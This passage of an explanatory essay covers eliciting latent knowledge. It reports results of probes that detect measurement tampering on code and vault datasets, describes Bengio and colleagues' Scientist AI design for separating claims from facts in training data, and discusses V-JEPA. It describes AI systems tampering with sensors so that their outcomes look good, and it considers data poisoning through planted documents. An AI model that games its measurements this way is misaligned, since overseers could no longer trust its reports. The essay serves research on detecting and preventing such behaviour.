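The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gets 0.5. On the vault dataset, with a model of 350 million parameters, the evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The methods did about as well on kinds of code left out of training. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the methods compare with a probe trained on the true answers. Its results section says that none came close, while a summary table says that four did.

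On the stories, all three probes beat the simple baselines but scored well below the supervised result. Some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the evidence and dirtiness probes beat the baselines. On function correctness, which resembles a problem that programmers face, no method beat the baselines. The underlying models also predicted the measurements in that dataset poorly.

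The researchers point out that in the last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. A wrong program that passes some tests and fails others isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat. This fits the idea that disagreement makes the method work, but the datasets differ in many other ways too. The researchers' explanation for exclusion fine-tuning has weaker support. They designed it to break the link between signs of tampering and the combined forecast, but a version without part of the procedure scored 0.90, so they doubt that this explains its result.

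These results are from 2023 and cover models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The datasets were fixed in advance, so no system was trying to avoid detection. A search that selects plans by their measurements would favour tampering that succeeds on all of them, leaving few disagreements between them to train on. The researchers suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a system to tamper in a setting where it does little harm. They also note that tampering by an outsider can confuse the detector. If the AI system defends the sensors against an attack, there are signs of tampering even though the final readings are accurate.

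Larger models can also answer questions directly, and GPT-4 could have solved some of the datasets this way. The researchers trained smaller models because they expect prompting to fail in the cases that matter most. Text on the web contains plenty of evidence about what people think is in a vault, but no answers that required more understanding than people have. A prompted model would therefore probably report what people believe, as the simulator does.

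### Claims and facts in different forms

Reading the hidden state is difficult partly because ordinary training never gives it a name. Bengio and colleagues propose naming it in the training data. Their Scientist AI is a predictor that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in natural language. Before training, software rewrites every source into one of two forms.

A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source, venue and time. The software uses this form by default, and it covers newspapers, forum posts and published scientific theories. It also covers text that can't be true or false, so "Hello!" becomes a statement that a certain person said "Hello!". Factual syntax states something directly, without a speaker. Bengio and colleagues reserve it in the data for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have actually run, and proven statements.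 They call rewriting the data this way epistemic contextualization.

Their example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose website says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training file would say that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. The claim itself, in factual syntax, becomes a hidden variable to which the predictor has to assign a probability. Training handles such a record as follows:

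1. A second learned model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the record. It must include the statement that the claim is true.
2. The predictor gives this statement a probability, and gives the record a probability both if the claim is true and if it is false.
3. It combines these into a forecast of the record.
4. Training lowers the loss on the forecast, which also adjusts the probability that the claim is true.

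If $c$ is the record of the claim and $x$ is the claim itself, the simplest version of the third step is

$$Q(c) = Q(x)\,Q(c\mid x) + Q(\neg x)\,Q(c\mid \neg x)$$

This is the same sum over states of the world as in the camera model, with the truth of the claim as the state and the speaker as the camera.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor starts by giving the flat-Earth claim even odds. The society would almost certainly publish the claim either way, with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.98 if not, so the publication changes the odds by only 1%. Measurements of gravity matter more, because falling objects accelerate at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, but a flat Earth accelerating upward as a whole would give the same figure everywhere. If such readings are 500 times as likely on a round, spinning Earth as on a flat one, the probability of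 the claim falls to 0.2%.

This design would also let a user who wants the recipe for the superconducting material condition on the statement that such a material exists, and not only on reports of it. That would rule out every explanation in which nobody has found one. The recipe would still come from a document in the predicted world, and its writer could be wrong.

### What fixes the meaning of a factual statement

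All of this assumes that "the river is high" in factual syntax refers to the river, which the formula alone doesn't ensure. Suppose a claim appears in 60% of relevant cases. The predictor can account for this by giving the claim a probability of 0.8 of being true, with sources repeating it 70% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. It can equally give the claim a probability of 0.2, with sources repeating it 20% of the time if it is true and 70% if it is false. Both versions forecast 60%, but the second swaps the meanings of "true" and "false". Only links to other statements, such as measurements in the same syntax, can rule out the swap.

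Bengio and colleagues rely on such links, which they call semantic anchoring. The same words name a hidden fact and appear inside the claims people make about it. The fact must fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many sources. They expect a predictor to compress the data best by learning one shared meaning. They also argue that facts usually cause beliefs and beliefs cause claims, so one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. They describe these as assumptions that builders would have to test, and the paper reports no experiments.

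Swapped meanings are unlikely if the file contains many measurements. It is more plausible that "x" comes to mean "informed people believe x". For much of the twentieth century, doctors wrote that stress and stomach acid caused most stomach ulcers, until researchers found that a bacterium caused many of them. A predictor trained on the earlier text could use one hidden variable for the cause of ulcers and another for medical opinion. The opinion variable would predict the textbooks better, so training could attach factual statements about ulcers to it. The result would be another form of the reporter that simulates a judge.

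If the available measurements left room for another cause, a predictor that had learned the intended meaning would give the stress theory a high probability at most, while still predicting with near certainty that a textbook would state it. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing a predictor's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether a text would state it, along with paraphrase, translation and contradiction tests. A predictor trained only on old text would allow a stronger test, because people now have better answers to some of the questions and could check the predictor's answers against them.

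Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that factual syntax will be rare outside science and mathematics. Most documents would become communication acts, so the predictor might never learn to use the factual form for history or politics. They reply that the required hidden variable gives the predictor practice with the factual form in every subject where people make claims. This ensures that the predictor uses the form, but it doesn't show that the meaning learned from physics carries over to subjects in which the file has no measurements.

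They also discuss contested claims, such as moral ones. They argue that the method doesn't assume an answer to whether moral statements can be true or false, because a record like "this person said torture is wrong" is true or false on any philosophical view. If moral claims do have truth values, they don't promise that the predictor will find them.

Bengio and colleagues' reply on eliciting latent knowledge is more limited. The Explainer must express hidden variables in words, and the forecast depends on the probabilities of those statements, so an explanation that didn't support its conclusion would raise the loss. People can query the hidden variables directly, without training a reporter on human judgements. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might represent things that never appear as statements, and call the problem only partially mitigated, which is consistent with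 the impossibility theorem.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable tags supports the Scientist AI design only indirectly, because Scientist AI would also have to track which source made each claim.

### Is a direct measurement still a record?

Bengio and colleagues specify only requirements for the rewriting step, so somebody would have to build software that reads an enormous collection of documents and decides which statements should be written in factual syntax. Writing statements as claims by default helps, because treating a fact as a claim loses little. Treating a claim as a fact is a more serious mistake. In the formal setup, the predictor conditions on every observation in the file as true, so a false statement in factual syntax gets a probability of 1.

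In the jammed river gauge example, after a "normal" reading in a storm, the camera model gave a probability of 0.98 that the river was high. If the file records that reading as the fact that the river was at its normal level, the probability that the river was high is zero, and no number of flood stories can raise it. If the file instead records that the gauge sent the word "normal" at six o'clock, the record is true and the predictor can still infer the jam.

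The second wording treats the gauge's reading like a person's statement. The proposal by Bengio and colleagues doesn't forbid this, but it lists a "directly measured value" among the things that get factual syntax, and its rule that the Explainer must consider whether a claim is true covers only communication acts. Designers would have to extend that rule to instruments and decide how far to take it, because "the gauge sent 'normal'" is itself something that a receiver logged and a database stored. Each further step is less likely to be wrong, and at some point they would have to accept a record as given.

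The same question applies to scientific data. Bengio and colleagues expect observations from medical studies and replicated experiments to supply direct training in factual syntax. These observations usually reach a file through a paper, and a researcher can fabricate a table as easily as a sentence. Developers can run a program themselves instead of relying on someone's account of its output, but code can still change what the program reports, as the vault dataset shows.

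Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may introduce rare errors. They recommend checks on data quality and more frequent refusals to answer when the stakes are high. They argue that their design partly protects against deliberately planted documents, because a planted claim enters the file only as something somebody said. This protection fails if an attacker can fool the rewriting software, and they don't rule out such attacks. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to make the trained predictor cause a particular outcome.

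The predictor would be trained from scratch rather than from an existing language model, which has already learned from text without the two forms. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a cheaper experiment, training an existing language model further on rewritten data, could still provide evidence about the design by testing whether the distinction between the two forms holds up. A failure, however, might come from the model's earlier training.

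### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

Some researchers change what a model predicts without labelling claims or facts. V-JEPA, a joint-embedding video model from Meta, hides parts of a clip and encodes the visible parts with one network. A predictor estimates a second network's encoding of the hidden parts from this, and training penalises the distance between the estimate and the second network's actual encoding. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's, which helps prevent both networks from producing the same output for every clip.

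The encoding can leave out details that are nearly impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, while still representing the tree.

But as in other latent-space models, the encoding comes from the footage, so if a thief has covered the lens with a picture of a diamond, the target is an encoding of that picture. The method removes much of the recording's fine detail, such as random sensor speckle, but faults that follow a pattern can remain. A picture that stays in front of the lens is as predictable as a real diamond, so it can remain too.

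The filter also selects for predictability, not for whether something is part of the event. A thief who enters without warning is hard to predict from the earlier frames, just as a leaf's movement is, so an encoding that drops whatever it can't forecast might drop the thief as well.
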